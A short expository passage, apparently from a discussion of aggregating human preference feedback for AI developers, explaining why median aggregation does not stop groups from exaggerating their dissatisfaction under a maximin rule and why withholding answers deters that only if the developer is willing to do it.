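The method is meant to maximize average reward, so it doesn't replace maximin. Taking a median also wouldn't make reports of a group's zero trustworthy. A median limits the influence of a few extreme answers, but under maximin every member of a group has the same reason to make the group look worse off, and if most of them exaggerate, the median will be exaggerated too. A developer might discourage this by giving nothing to people who claim that a response is worse than nothing, but the threat is credible only if the developer is willing to withhold useful answers.
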